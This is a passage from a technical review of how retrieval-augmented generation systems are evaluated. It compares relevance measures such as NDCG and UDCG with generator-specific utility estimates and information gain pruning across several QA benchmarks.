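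Salemi and Zamani had obtained much better results with stricter grading. They trained T5-small, a generator with only 60 million parameters, for each task and gave it 50 passages per question. They calculated how closely several kinds of label agreed with the quality of the output. The table gives Kendall's tau for the best ranking measure in each case after a BM25 search. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

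| Task | Human labels | Passage contains the answer | eRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (NQ) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.05 | does not apply | 0.59 |
| Dialogue (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.02 | does not apply | 0.50 |

Human relevance labels hardly predicted the results for fact-checking and dialogue. This may be partly because the labels were for whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage from a relevant page as relevant. Checking whether a passage contained the answer worked considerably better where it was possible. *Recall Is Not Enough* uses a similar check on the final context.

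### How closely the measures track answers

For their main experiment, Trappolini and colleagues made ten contexts for each question, each with five passages drawn at random from the top 25. Half of the contexts contained a relevant passage. They ranked the contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. They then used Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well this ranking agreed with the rankings that different retrieval measures produced.

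For NDCG, the correlation ranged from 0.24 (Qwen 7B on PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions) to 0.75 (Llama 70B on the biomedical questions). Other experiments, with information gain pruning, which scores passages by how much they reduce the generator's uncertainty, have found correlations near or below zero. UDCG correlated more strongly than NDCG in all 30 combinations of generator and dataset, and more strongly than every ordinary measure in 28 of them. The UDCG paper reports an average improvement over NDCG of 36%, but the correlations in its results average 0.54 for NDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, an increase of about 18%.

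Precision, which just counts relevant passages, averaged 0.58, so a good part of the improvement came from giving up NDCG's discount for lower positions. The results for NQ show what each change contributed, on average over the six generators:

| Measure | Correlation with outcome on NQ |
|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.52 |
| Precision (no discount for position) | 0.55 |
| UDCG without the distractor term | 0.58 |
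| UDCG | 0.61 |

The third row replaces precision's yes-or-no relevance with the chance that the generator answers from the passage. This change improved the prediction of answer quality slightly more than the penalty for distractors did.

The design of the experiment favours all of these measures, and UDCG most of all. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference and the context contains a relevant passage. Half of the contexts contain none, so their answers cannot count as correct even if they match the reference. Any measure based on relevance gets much of the ranking right for this reason alone. UDCG combines the same relevance labels with the generator's probability of abstaining on each passage, measured under the same prompt that produces the final answers. When a context has no relevant passage, the outcome depends only on whether the generator abstains, so UDCG is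 using abstention on individual passages to predict abstention on the whole context.

Trappolini and colleagues chose the rule to credit the search only for answers that the retrieved text supports. That makes sense for a system whose users need sources. But the experiment does not measure how much the passages improve on the closed-book answer.

A later comparison found that UDCG predicted answer correctness no better than mean reciprocal rank, a much simpler measure that considers only the position of the first relevant passage. *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used the same five datasets and three generators from the same model families, gave each generator the top ten passages, and graded each answer as correct or not. The correlations with correctness averaged 0.40 for UDCG, 0.41 for mean reciprocal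 rank and 0.38 for NDCG. The study calculated these correlations across different questions with one context each, whereas Trappolini and colleagues compared different contexts for the same question. Some questions are harder than others whatever the passages are, which probably lowers all the correlations in the later study.

### Does the order of passages matter?

NDCG discounts lower positions because a reader may stop partway down the list. A generator processes the whole prompt, but position can still affect how well it uses a passage. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 7B's accuracy was 80.8% with the passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last, next to the question. Hard distractors were also more harmful at the beginning or end than in the middle.

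With real search results, these position effects largely disappeared. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in several ways, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the generator's best positions, and none did significantly better than a random order. For Llama 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. They suggest that relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so good positions help both. Similarly, in the UDCG experiments, a version of the metric with a separate trained weight for each position had almost the same average correlation as the version that ignores position.

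*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2025) reports one contrary result. Reversing monoT5's ranking, so that the best passage came last, reduced the benefit of retrieval on a large set of web searches. With 15 passages, the benefit over the closed-book answer fell from 9.2% to 6.1%; with two passages, it hardly changed. Ordering may therefore matter for some generators and long contexts, but no arrangement works best everywhere.

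### Does relevance predict the gain over the closed-book answer?

The same study is one of the few to measure how much retrieval adds to what the generator already knows. Tian and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer web searches with and without passages. They scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the nearest passage that human judges had marked as relevant, and defined utility as the percentage change in this score when passages were added. On 43 searches from a 2019 benchmark, five passages known to be relevant raised the score by 12.5% on average. The top five from BM25 raised it by 10.0% and the top five from monoT5 by 9.9%, while five irrelevant passages lowered it by 0.6%.

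For individual searches, the correlation between NDCG and this gain was positive but small, and it shrank as the context grew. Some highly relevant contexts brought little benefit, but none with low relevance brought a large one. This suggests that relevance is necessary for a context to be useful, but not sufficient. However, this measure of gain also depends on relevance, because an answer scores well by resembling a relevant passage. An answer that copies such a passage scores well even if it is a poor reply.

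The researchers' next study, *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026), avoided this problem by comparing answers to NQ questions with reference answers. It also replaced human relevance labels, which a working system would not have, with estimates of the top two passages' relevance based on signals such as the search scores and the similarity between passages. A combination of these estimates had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.30 with the token F1 of the answer, but only 0.20 to 0.22 with the gain in F1 over the closed-book answer. Adding the generator's own probabilities for the passage text and measures of readability and quality raised the correlation with the gain to at most 0.24.

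The gain is harder to predict because it depends on what the generator can already answer without passages. When given only the NQ question of who has won the most MVP awards in the NBA, Llama-3-8B correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It answered incorrectly when the context included a relevant passage stating that "he" won the award a record six times, without giving the name. The passage therefore has negative single-passage utility, even though it gets full credit for relevance.

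On average, though, better search still produced better answers. With two passages per question, mean F1 was 0.33 for BM25, 0.40 when monoT5 reranked the BM25 results, and 0.48 for an embedding search. Relevance is therefore more reliable for choosing a search system than for predicting how much the passages will help with a particular question.

### Reading usefulness from the generator's reasoning

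All the scores so far rate each passage separately. Saleminezhad and colleagues instead look at what the generator does with the whole context. In TUG-Cite, the most successful version of their method, the generator reasons step by step, cites a numbered passage for each step, and replies "NO-RESPONSE" if the evidence is insufficient. Cited passages get credit, but the method reduces or removes this credit if the generator abstains. A context's score is based on the average credit of its passages. TUG-Cite needs only one run of the generator, whereas UDCG needs one for each passage.

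TUG-Cite's average correlation with correct answers was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for mean reciprocal rank. Much of this gap may come from TUG-Cite's rule that removes credit when the generator abstains. A generator that abstains has not answered correctly, so the rule builds part of the outcome into the score. Two other versions, whose formulas lack this rule, did only slightly better than mean reciprocal rank. One compares the meaning of each passage with the reasoning text and averaged 0.42, and the other asks the generator how much it relied on each passage and averaged 0.44. Saleminezhad and colleagues did not test citations without the abstention rule, so how much the citations themselves contribute is unknown.

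A cited passage also may not support the answer. When the generator also had to label each passage's role, it labeled 12.4% of its cited passages as background or irrelevant. The generator produces citations only after reading the full context, so they can't be used to select passages for that answer, though they could still help evaluate a search system.

Some evidence suggests that an answer can depend on the passages it cites. *DocTrace* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long documents and cites the blocks it used. For questions the system had answered correctly, hiding the cited blocks changed the answer in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%). Hiding the same number of uncited blocks changed it in 30 of 313 (9.6%).

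## Estimating what a passage is worth to a particular generator

A generator produces its citations too late to help choose its passages, so a system has to estimate each passage's worth before the generator writes the final answer. The natural quantity to estimate is single-passage utility, u(d), which is the generator's accuracy with passage d alone minus its closed-book accuracy. Measuring u(d) requires the correct answer, so a deployed system must use a substitute. In the main experiment on this question, selecting passages by directly measured utility raised accuracy by 6 to 25 percentage points, while the best substitutes raised it by about one.

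### Estimates that use the correct answer

The most direct method is to run the generator once with the passage and once without it, then grade both answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a single pair of runs can only give a u(d) of −1, 0 or +1. A passage with half of the evidence for a multi-hop question scores 0 if the generator still answers incorrectly, even if the passage brought it closer to the right answer.

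The likelihood of the known answer is a finer measure. Here the generator doesn't write anything. It processes the question, the passage and the correct answer, and the system adds up the log probabilities that the generator assigns to the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(d) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, d)$$

where a is the correct answer and a_t its t-th token. Subtracting the same sum without the passage gives the gain but, as with eRAG, leaves the ranking unchanged. REPLUG, which Shi and colleagues published in 2023, used likelihoods of this kind to train a search model. The more probable a passage made the right text, the higher the search model learned to rank it.

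This measure's weakness is that it depends on the exact wording of the reference answer. If the reference is "United Kingdom" and the generator tends to write "Britain", a passage can lead it to the right answer without making the reference much more probable.

*SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that the generator's answer has the correct meaning. The generator first writes ten answers without the passage, with some randomness so that they vary. A small entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, groups the answers that mean the same thing and finds the group that matches the reference. The score is the total probability of the answers in that group. The system then repeats the procedure with the passage in the context, and the passage's utility is the change in score. If three of the ten answers are right without the passage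 and eight with it, and all the answers carry equal weight, the utility is 0.5. A second version skips the grouping and gives each answer partial credit for how closely it matches the reference.

The formula in *SePer* (short for "semantic perplexity") returns the probability of a correct answer, so a useful passage raises the score. This is the reverse of ordinary perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is better when lower.

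Sampling takes a lot of computation. Scoring 20 candidate passages for one question requires 210 generated answers: 10 for each passage and 10 with no passage. Going from 10 samples to 20 improved the results by less than 1%, so 10 is probably enough, but even that is far too many for routine selection.

Dai and colleagues tested the score on human-labeled passages, with Llama-2-7B as the generator. For simple questions, they gave a passage a true utility of 1 if annotators had marked it as evidence and 0 otherwise, and removed questions the generator could already answer. For multi-hop questions with n steps, they gave each evidence passage a true utility of 1/n. The score's correlation with these values was 0.77 on NQ, 0.91 on SQuAD and between 0.46 and 0.66 on four multi-hop datasets. Grading the sampled answers by word overlap (ROUGE) instead of meaning lowered the correlation to 0.69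 on NQ and 0.81 on SQuAD, so most of the agreement comes from testing passages on the generator and a smaller part from comparing meanings.

However, the test defines "true utility" as human relevance on questions the generator can't answer. It therefore can't show whether the score is right when a passage that humans consider good evidence fails to help a particular generator, which is where a measure of utility would be most valuable. The theory behind the score also assumes that an irrelevant passage doesn't change the probability of a correct answer. The experiments with distractors contradict this assumption, but the score can still handle distractors because it goes negative when a passage makes the correct answer less probable.

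Measures like this are still useful for evaluating a system's components. Dai and colleagues found that medium-sized generators gained the most from retrieval, possibly because they know less than large ones and make better use of the passages than small ones. A reranker that chose five of 20 candidates improved the score on most datasets but lowered it on NQ.

### Estimates that work without it

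Attention scoring averages the attention weights that the answer's tokens assign to each passage and treats a high average as a sign of usefulness. These weights control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one as the model writes. The method requires access to the model's internal values, which commercial services generally don't provide.

In another approach, the generator reads all the candidates and writes a draft answer, and the system computes ℓ(d) with the draft in place of the correct answer. If the draft is wrong, the passages that support the error get the highest scores.

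The system can also prompt the model to judge which passages are useful. The prompt can cover one passage at a time or list them all for the model to select from or rank, and it can include a draft answer. Unlike the yes/no prompts for relevance, these prompts are about whether a passage would help the model answer correctly, and sometimes whether the information is new to it.

| Estimate | Needs the correct answer? | What it needs from the generator |
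|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the passage | yes | written answers |
| Likelihood of the known answer | yes | token probabilities |
| SePer | yes | many sampled answers and their probabilities |
| Attention | no | internal weights |
| Likelihood of a draft answer | no | a draft and token probabilities |
| Asking about one passage at a time | no | one reply per passage |
| Asking about the whole list | no | one reply |

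The first three can't run in deployment, but they can supply training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata train a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to one target generator. Such a predictor needs known answers only during training.

*Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the verbal method. It uses the example of why leaves change color. A passage about tourists who come to see autumn leaves is relevant, but only a passage about the breakdown of chlorophyll helps answer the question. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-3.5, ten candidate passages per question. Some contained the real evidence, some were irrelevant, and some had been altered to support a false answer. The models generally identified the evidence better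 when asked about usefulness than when asked about relevance. They also did better when shown the whole list than when they judged passages singly or in pairs, and comparing ten passages in pairs takes 45 comparisons. Their choices depended on where the evidence appeared in the list, so the researchers also tried combining the choices from several runs.

The models readily accepted false passages that another language model had written from scratch. A verbal judgment therefore seems to measure whether a passage appears to answer the question, and it offers little protection against convincing but false passages.

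### Useful sets for four generators

In *LLM-Specific Utility*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues compared several of these estimates with directly measured utility. Their benchmark, SpecUBench, has about 40,000 questions from six datasets: NQ, TriviaQA (trivia questions), the factual questions in MS MARCO, FEVER (claims to check) and the multi-hop sets HotpotQA and 2WikiQA. They retrieved 20 candidate passages for each question with the embedding model BGE-M3. The generators were Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

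Each generator answered every question once with no passage and once with each candidate alone. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the generator always chose the most probable next token. They graded the responses with their lenient test and labeled a passage useful if the generator failed without it and succeeded with it. The passages labeled useful for a question form that generator's useful set.

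Under this label, no passage can count as useful if the generator already answers correctly from memory. A lucky guess has the same effect, which matters most on FEVER because there are only two possible verdicts. The label also does not separate harmful passages from useless ones, since a passage that turns a right answer into a wrong one has a utility of −1 but is labeled 0, the same as an irrelevant passage.

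The next table shows how accurately the smallest and largest generators answered with different passages in the context. The human gold passages are those that annotators marked as evidence, whether or not the search found them.

| Passages in the context | Llama 8B, NQ | Qwen3-32B, NQ | Llama 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | Llama 8B, MS MARCO | Qwen3-32B, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
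| None (closed-book) | 36.2% | 34.5% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Top 20 from the search | 58.1% | 64.1% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 40.5% | 47.6% |
| Human gold passages | 70.5% | 73.6% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 60.3% | 70.7% |
| Own useful set from the top 20 | 76.2% | 78.4% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Own useful set from the top 20 and the gold passages | 80.3% | 82.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 67.6% | 75.5% |

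On NQ, removing passages from the search results was enough to raise Llama's accuracy by 18 points. Llama also scored almost six points higher with its useful set from the top 20 than with the human gold passages. The advantage over gold passages was smaller on MS MARCO, where Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with its own useful set from the top 20 than with the gold passages.

These results come from oracle selection, and two features of the test favor a generator's own set. First, when that set is empty, the generator answers from memory, so passages can't mislead it on questions it can already answer. It fails only when it doesn't know the answer and no candidate helped. Zhang and colleagues exclude questions with empty sets when they evaluate how well a method identifies useful passages, but their accuracy figures appear to include them. If Llama's 76.2% covered only questions with at least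 one useful passage, it would be close to 100%, because Llama had already answered each of those questions correctly from every passage in the set.

Second, when the useful set contains one passage, the final test repeats the run that produced the label, so the answer is guaranteed to be right.

When given all 20 passages, Qwen3-32B correctly answered only 89.3% of the NQ questions it could answer from memory. Using empty sets for those questions raises accuracy over the whole dataset by 3.7 points, about a quarter of the total 14.3-point gain. The rest comes from choosing useful passages for the questions it could not answer from memory, which raised accuracy on them from about 51% to 67%.

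### When the evidence doesn't help

Only about half of the human gold passages for NQ and MS MARCO were in a given generator's useful set. Empty useful sets explain part of this, but some gold passages also fail on questions where the generator needs help. When Llama had a useful set drawn only from the gold passages, it scored 77.0% on NQ. Excluding the questions it already knew, its success rate was about 64%, so the gold passages did not lead to an accepted answer for roughly a third of the remaining questions. Some of these failures may be correct answers worded differently from the reference.

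Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the passages are hard for the generators to read. As evidence, they report that gold passages in a generator's useful set had lower perplexity for that generator than gold passages outside it, meaning the generator could predict their text more easily. This held even between gold passages with similar content. However, this is a correlation, and easily predicted passages may differ in other ways, such as by stating the answer more directly. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same passage in easier and harder language and measure whether its utility changes.

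### Do useful passages transfer between generators?

If utility depends on the generator, passages chosen for one generator should work less well for another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each generator the useful sets of the other three. The table shows accuracy on NQ when the useful sets are drawn from the top 20 passages and the human gold passages combined.

| Generator that answers | Llama 8B's sets | Qwen3-8B's sets | Qwen3-14B's sets | Qwen3-32B's sets | Human gold passages |
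|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | **80.3%** | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | **78.6%** | 64.0% | 61.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 70.1% | **80.7%** | 68.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 71.9% | 72.5% | **82.2%** | 73.6% |

Every generator did best with its own sets and worse with another generator's sets than with the human gold passages. But in ten of the 12 cases, another generator's sets still led to better answers than the whole pool of candidates. The sets lose much of their value in transfer but usually not all of it, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that useful sets do not transfer is too strong.

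Much of that loss comes from the empty sets. When Llama can answer a question from memory, its useful set is empty, so another generator that uses this set gets no passages even if it needs them. Llama could answer 36.2% of the NQ questions from memory and Qwen3-8B only 24.7%. On at least 11.5% of the questions, therefore, Llama's set was empty and Qwen3-8B could not answer without passages. With its own sets, Qwen3-8B answered 72% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. At that rate, the missing passages account for at least eight of the 21 points between its results with its own sets and with Llama's. They account for more if Qwen3-8B could also answer some questions from memory that Llama couldn't, which is likely.

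The rest of the table fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B could answer the fewest questions from memory, followed by Qwen3-14B (30.4%), Qwen3-32B (34.5%) and Llama. For three of the four generators, the fewer questions another model could answer from memory, the better its sets worked. The exception is Qwen3-32B, which did slightly better with Qwen3-14B's sets than with Qwen3-8B's. If differences in reading ability were the main obstacle, there would be no obvious reason for the model that could answer the fewest questions to supply the best sets.

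Zhang and colleagues also report that models from the same family have more similar needs, since the Qwen models did worst with Llama's sets. They did worst partly because Llama knew the most answers and so had the most empty sets. But Qwen3-32B knew almost as many, and Qwen3-14B still scored 4.2 points higher with Qwen3-32B's sets than with Llama's. The two Qwen models may know many of the same answers, so that Qwen3-32B's empty sets often fall on questions Qwen3-14B can answer without passages, or they may read passages in similar ways. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

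A cleaner test would compare useful sets only on questions that both generators get wrong from memory. Any remaining loss would then reflect how the generators use the passages, apart from the advantage a generator has when the test repeats its labeling runs. The available results support the claim that utility is specific to a generator, but the evidence is clearer for differences in what generators can answer from memory than for differences in how they use passages.

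### What the generators choose for themselves

When the generators weren't given the correct answer, they found some of the useful passages but missed many. Zhang and colleagues had each generator rank its 20 candidates and scored the rankings with NDCG@5, counting passages in the useful set as correct. They averaged the results over the six datasets and tested attention only on the two smallest generators.

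| Ranking method | Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 0.523 | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.512 |
| Attention | 0.382 | 0.445 | | |
| Likelihood of a draft answer | 0.613 | 0.638 | 0.643 | 0.627 |
| Asking for a ranked list | 0.589 | 0.638 | 0.645 | 0.632 |
| Asking for a ranked list, with a draft answer | 0.604 | 0.646 | 0.652 | 0.640 |

Ranking passages by their average attention weight worked worse than leaving the candidates in their original order. The reranker by Yan and colleagues also uses attention and gets good results, but it learned from relevance labels how to turn attention into a score. A plain average of the weights evidently does not show which passages a generator needs.

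The likelihood method depends heavily on the quality of the draft answer. It was the best method for all four generators on TriviaQA, where answers based on the 20 candidates were right about 90% of the time. On MS MARCO, where fewer than half were right, it ranked the passages worse than the original search did for all three Qwen models. Asking for a ranked list with a draft answer beat the original search on both datasets, so a bad draft seems to do less damage when the model can also judge the passages directly.

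When the generators had to select a set of passages instead of ranking them, showing them the whole list also worked better than asking about one passage at a time. The bigger models did not select more accurately. Qwen3-32B scored below the 8B and 14B models on F1, which combines the share of selected passages that are useful with the share of useful passages selected. It chose fewer passages and missed more of the useful ones. On NQ, 54% of the passages it chose were useful to it, and it chose 58% of all the passages that were.

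Extra reasoning did not solve the problem either. When Qwen3-14B reasoned before selecting passages from the full NQ list, its F1 fell from 0.551 to 0.495. Using a draft answer without extra reasoning raised F1 from 0.551 to 0.573.

These modest improvements in selection had little effect on the answers. When generators used their own selections instead of all 20 candidates, overall accuracy rose from 58.6% to 59.5% for Llama and from 59.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-8B. On NQ alone, oracle selection from the same candidates had added 18 points for Llama and 16 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B did not benefit on NQ. It answered about 63.6% of questions correctly with its selection from the list, compared with 64.1% with all 20 passages and 78.4% with its oracle set.

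Selection still shortens the context. Across the six datasets, Qwen3-32B selected between two and eight passages per question on average, and its answers were about as good as with all 20. Keeping only the five passages it ranked highest gave the same average accuracy as keeping all 20, 69.2%, when known and unknown questions in each dataset are weighted equally. But only the final prompt is shorter, because the generator has to read all 20 candidates to write the draft and again to judge them. The method makes more sense if a cheaper model can do the judging.

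### Why the judges fall short

The generators were poor at identifying when they needed no passages. The prompt told them to select only passages with useful information outside their existing knowledge. On NQ questions with an empty useful set, Llama still selected 6.8 passages on average, only slightly fewer than the 7.5 it selected when the set was not empty. Qwen3-32B selected 3.9 and 4.7, respectively. Zhang and colleagues then added an explicit instruction that no passage is useful if the model can answer without it. On questions with empty sets, Qwen3-32B's average fell only from 3.9 to 3.8, while Llama's rose from 6.8 to 8.0.

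One reason may be that a model can't easily check what it knows by reading an instruction. A direct check would be to assess the model's answer without passages, but a fluent closed-book answer may be wrong. Oracle selection avoids this problem by grading the closed-book answer against the reference.

In practice, when a generator judges which passages are useful to it, it mostly picks those that look like good evidence for any generator. This explains why its selections, unlike the oracle sets, transfer well. Weaker generators often did better with a stronger model's choices than with their own. Llama, for example, answered more accurately with passages chosen by Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which utility that holds for any generator transfers better, while utility for a specific one could lead to better answers. So far, generator-specific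 utility has led to better answers mainly when the correct answer was available to identify the passages. For a deployed system, using one good judge for several generators looks like a better choice than having each generator judge for itself.

All four generators in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would probably answer more questions from memory, so deciding when to withhold passages could matter more. It might also predict more accurately which questions it can answer without them.

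Even perfect estimates of single-passage utility would not be enough for every question. On the 2WikiQA questions that Qwen3-32B couldn't answer from memory, it got 31.0% right with all 20 passages and 33.7% with a selection from the full list, but only 17.3% when it had judged each passage alone. These are multi-hop questions, where a passage can look useless by itself, like the one about the town's river in the clock example. Direct tests of single passages have a similar weakness. Saleminezhad and colleagues found that eRAG's scores correlated with the correctness of answers from ten passages at only 0.23 on average, compared with 0.38 for NDCG.

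## Scoring a passage by the drop in the generator's uncertainty

A system can measure how a passage changes the generator's confidence without knowing the correct answer. Information gain pruning, which Song and colleagues introduced in *Less Is More for RAG*, compares the generator's uncertainty with and without each candidate passage and keeps only those that reduce it enough. The method needs the probabilities of the tokens the generator considers at each step, but not labels, training or access to the generator's weights. In the main experiments, it improved the answers and, with room for five passages, shortened the prompts by about three quarters. However, much of the improvement came from giving the generator no passages, which happened for about two thirds of the questions.

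### From token probabilities to a score

The generator first drafts an answer with only the question in the prompt. It always chooses the most probable next token, and it stops after 32 tokens if it hasn't finished. The system ignores what the draft says and looks at how sure the generator was of each token. At each step it takes the K = 128 most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Dividing by log K gives a number between 0, when one token has all the probability, and 1, when all 128 are equally likely:

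$$h_t = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here p_t(v) is the rescaled probability of token v at step t. The average of h_t over the whole draft is the closed-book uncertainty, H(q). The generator then writes another draft for each candidate passage d, with that passage alone in the prompt, and the same calculation gives H(q, d). The passage's score is the difference, which Song and colleagues call its information gain:

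$$IG(d) = H(q) - H(q, d)$$

The system sorts the candidates by this score, drops every passage below a threshold, and puts the top M remaining passages in the final prompt. If fewer than M remain, the other slots stay empty.

An invented example shows the scale of the numbers. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits and log 128 is 7. Suppose the closed-book draft is four tokens long. At the first step, four tokens are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. At the second, two are equally likely, which gives 1 bit. The last two tokens are certain, so their entropy is 0. The average entropy is 0.75 bits, and dividing by 7 gives an uncertainty of 0.107. The table adds three passages, each of which also leads to a four-token draft.

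| In the prompt | Entropy at each step (bits) | Uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.107 | |
| Passage P | 0.47, 0, 0, 0 | 0.017 | +0.090 |
| Passage Q | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.071 | +0.036 |
| Passage R | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.143 | −0.036 |

With P, the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has a probability of 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A threshold of 0 keeps both P and Q, but raising it to 0.05 removes Q. The score doesn't depend on whether the more probable token is correct.

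Since H(q, d) can't be negative, a passage's gain can't exceed H(q), the closed-book uncertainty. If H(q) is below 0.05, or about 0.35 bits per token, a threshold of 0.05 rejects every passage, however good. The threshold therefore also tests how confident the generator is before it sees any passage.

The other consequence comes from averaging over the draft. Suppose the generator writes a 32-token sentence and is certain of everything except one token of a name, where all 128 options are equally likely. The average uncertainty is 1/32, or 0.031, so this question can't get a passage either. Real drafts usually contain some uncertainty at many steps, but part of it concerns the wording rather than the facts, so a passage can probably score well just by supplying a sentence for the generator to copy.

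### Ranking by gain and pruning by gain

Song and colleagues tested the method on NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA, SQuAD and AmbigQA, whose questions have more than one possible reading. BM25 retrieved the candidate passages and Qwen2.5-7B generated the answers. The table gives the average token F1 over the five datasets and the average length of the final prompt.

| Method | F1, M = 1 | Tokens, M = 1 | F1, M = 5 | Tokens, M = 5 |
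|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.221 | 217 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.274 | 216 | 0.286 | 837 |
| Yes/no prompt | 0.248 | 211 | 0.287 | 837 |
| Gain, ranking only | 0.249 | 216 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Gain, threshold 0 | 0.282 | 191 | 0.310 | 511 |
| Gain, threshold 0.05 | 0.312 | 115 | 0.322 | 203 |

Information gain has an advantage only once the threshold removes passages. When it is used only to rank passages and the context has room for one, it does as well as a yes/no relevance prompt and worse than the much faster cross-encoder. When there is room for all five candidates, no ranking makes much difference.

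The pattern was the same when Song and colleagues replaced BM25 with Contriever, an embedding search that gave worse results on these datasets. A threshold of 0.05 raised average F1 from 0.189 to 0.277 with one slot and from 0.236 to 0.282 with five.

Song and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds with one slot. On every dataset F1 rose to a peak, often near 0.05, and then fell as the threshold began to exclude useful evidence. PopQA has only test questions, so at least there, they tried the thresholds on the same questions that produced the results. This may make the chosen threshold look slightly better than it is, but the peaks were close enough together that the effect is probably small. The right threshold also depends on the generator, and they advise searching for it again when the model changes. The length of the drafts mattered more than K. Very short drafts gave unstable rankings,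 and F1 levelled off once both settings were moderately large.

### How often the context is empty

The prompt lengths indicate how many passages the method used. Going from one BM25 passage to five adds 620 tokens, so a passage takes about 155 tokens and the rest of the prompt about 62. With one slot and a threshold of 0.05, the average prompt was 115 tokens, which includes only about a third of a passage. Since each question gets either one passage or none, roughly 65% of the questions got none. With a threshold of 0, only about 17% got none.

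With five slots and a threshold of 0.05, questions got an average of 0.9 passages each. The same 35% of questions had at least one passage above the threshold, so those questions got about 2.6 passages each. The extra passages raised overall F1 by only 0.010 over the one-slot version.

The one-slot results also separate the effect of ranking from the effect of pruning. Both versions rank the passages the same way, so they put the same passage first, and pruning can only keep it in the prompt or remove it. The whole rise in F1 from 0.249 to 0.312 must therefore come from questions whose passage was removed. Using this ranking instead of BM25's raised F1 by 0.028, and pruning raised it by another 0.063.

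Withholding passages helped most when every candidate made the generator less certain. A threshold of 0 left 17% of questions without a passage, and this raised F1 on those questions by about 0.20 on average. Raising the threshold to 0.05 left another 49% without a passage, but raised their F1 by only about 0.06 on average. A negative score therefore seems to be a fairly good warning that a passage will hurt the answer, and a small positive score is a much weaker one.

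The final prompt instructs the generator to answer using only the documents, but the generator evidently answered from memory when there were none. On TriviaQA, about 22% of the questions got a passage. If the generator had left the rest unanswered, its F1 could have been at most about 0.22, but it was 0.513.

### The missing closed-book score

An obvious control would be to give the same generator no passages for any question, but Song and colleagues don't report that score. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 for Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval on the same NQ, TriviaQA and SQuAD questions. The next table compares those scores with the BM25 results from Song and colleagues. The last row is an estimate from prompt lengths. The two studies used different prompts, so small differences mean little.

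| Context | NQ | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Chen and colleagues) | 0.250 | 0.491 | 0.186 |
| One passage, BM25 order | 0.149 | 0.430 | 0.164 |
| One passage, ranked by gain | 0.185 | 0.457 | 0.188 |
| One passage, cross-encoder | 0.203 | 0.477 | 0.219 |
| At most one, threshold 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.513 | 0.235 |
| Five passages, BM25 order | 0.214 | 0.504 | 0.227 |
| At most five, threshold 0.05 | 0.257 | 0.520 | 0.248 |
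| Questions with no passage at 0.05 | 72% | 78% | 59% |

On all three datasets, the generator did better with no passage than with BM25's first result. On NQ, it also did better with no passage than with all five, and information gain pruning barely improved on the no-passage score.

The SQuAD results are more favourable to the method. The closed-book score is about the same as the score with the top passage by gain, so withholding every passage would not have helped. Withholding passages for 59% of the questions raised F1 by 0.047, so the threshold picked many of the right questions. The TriviaQA results fall in between.

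It is still unclear whether the threshold picks these questions by judging the passages or by detecting that the generator's uncertainty is already low. The shares in the last row fit the second explanation, since the generator went without passages most often on TriviaQA, where it can answer the most questions unaided, and least often on SQuAD, where it can answer the fewest. Comparing the threshold with a system that withholds passages whenever H(q) is low, and otherwise uses the cross-encoder's first choice, would settle much of this. That system would need only one draft per question and would have the better ranking on the questions where it uses passages.

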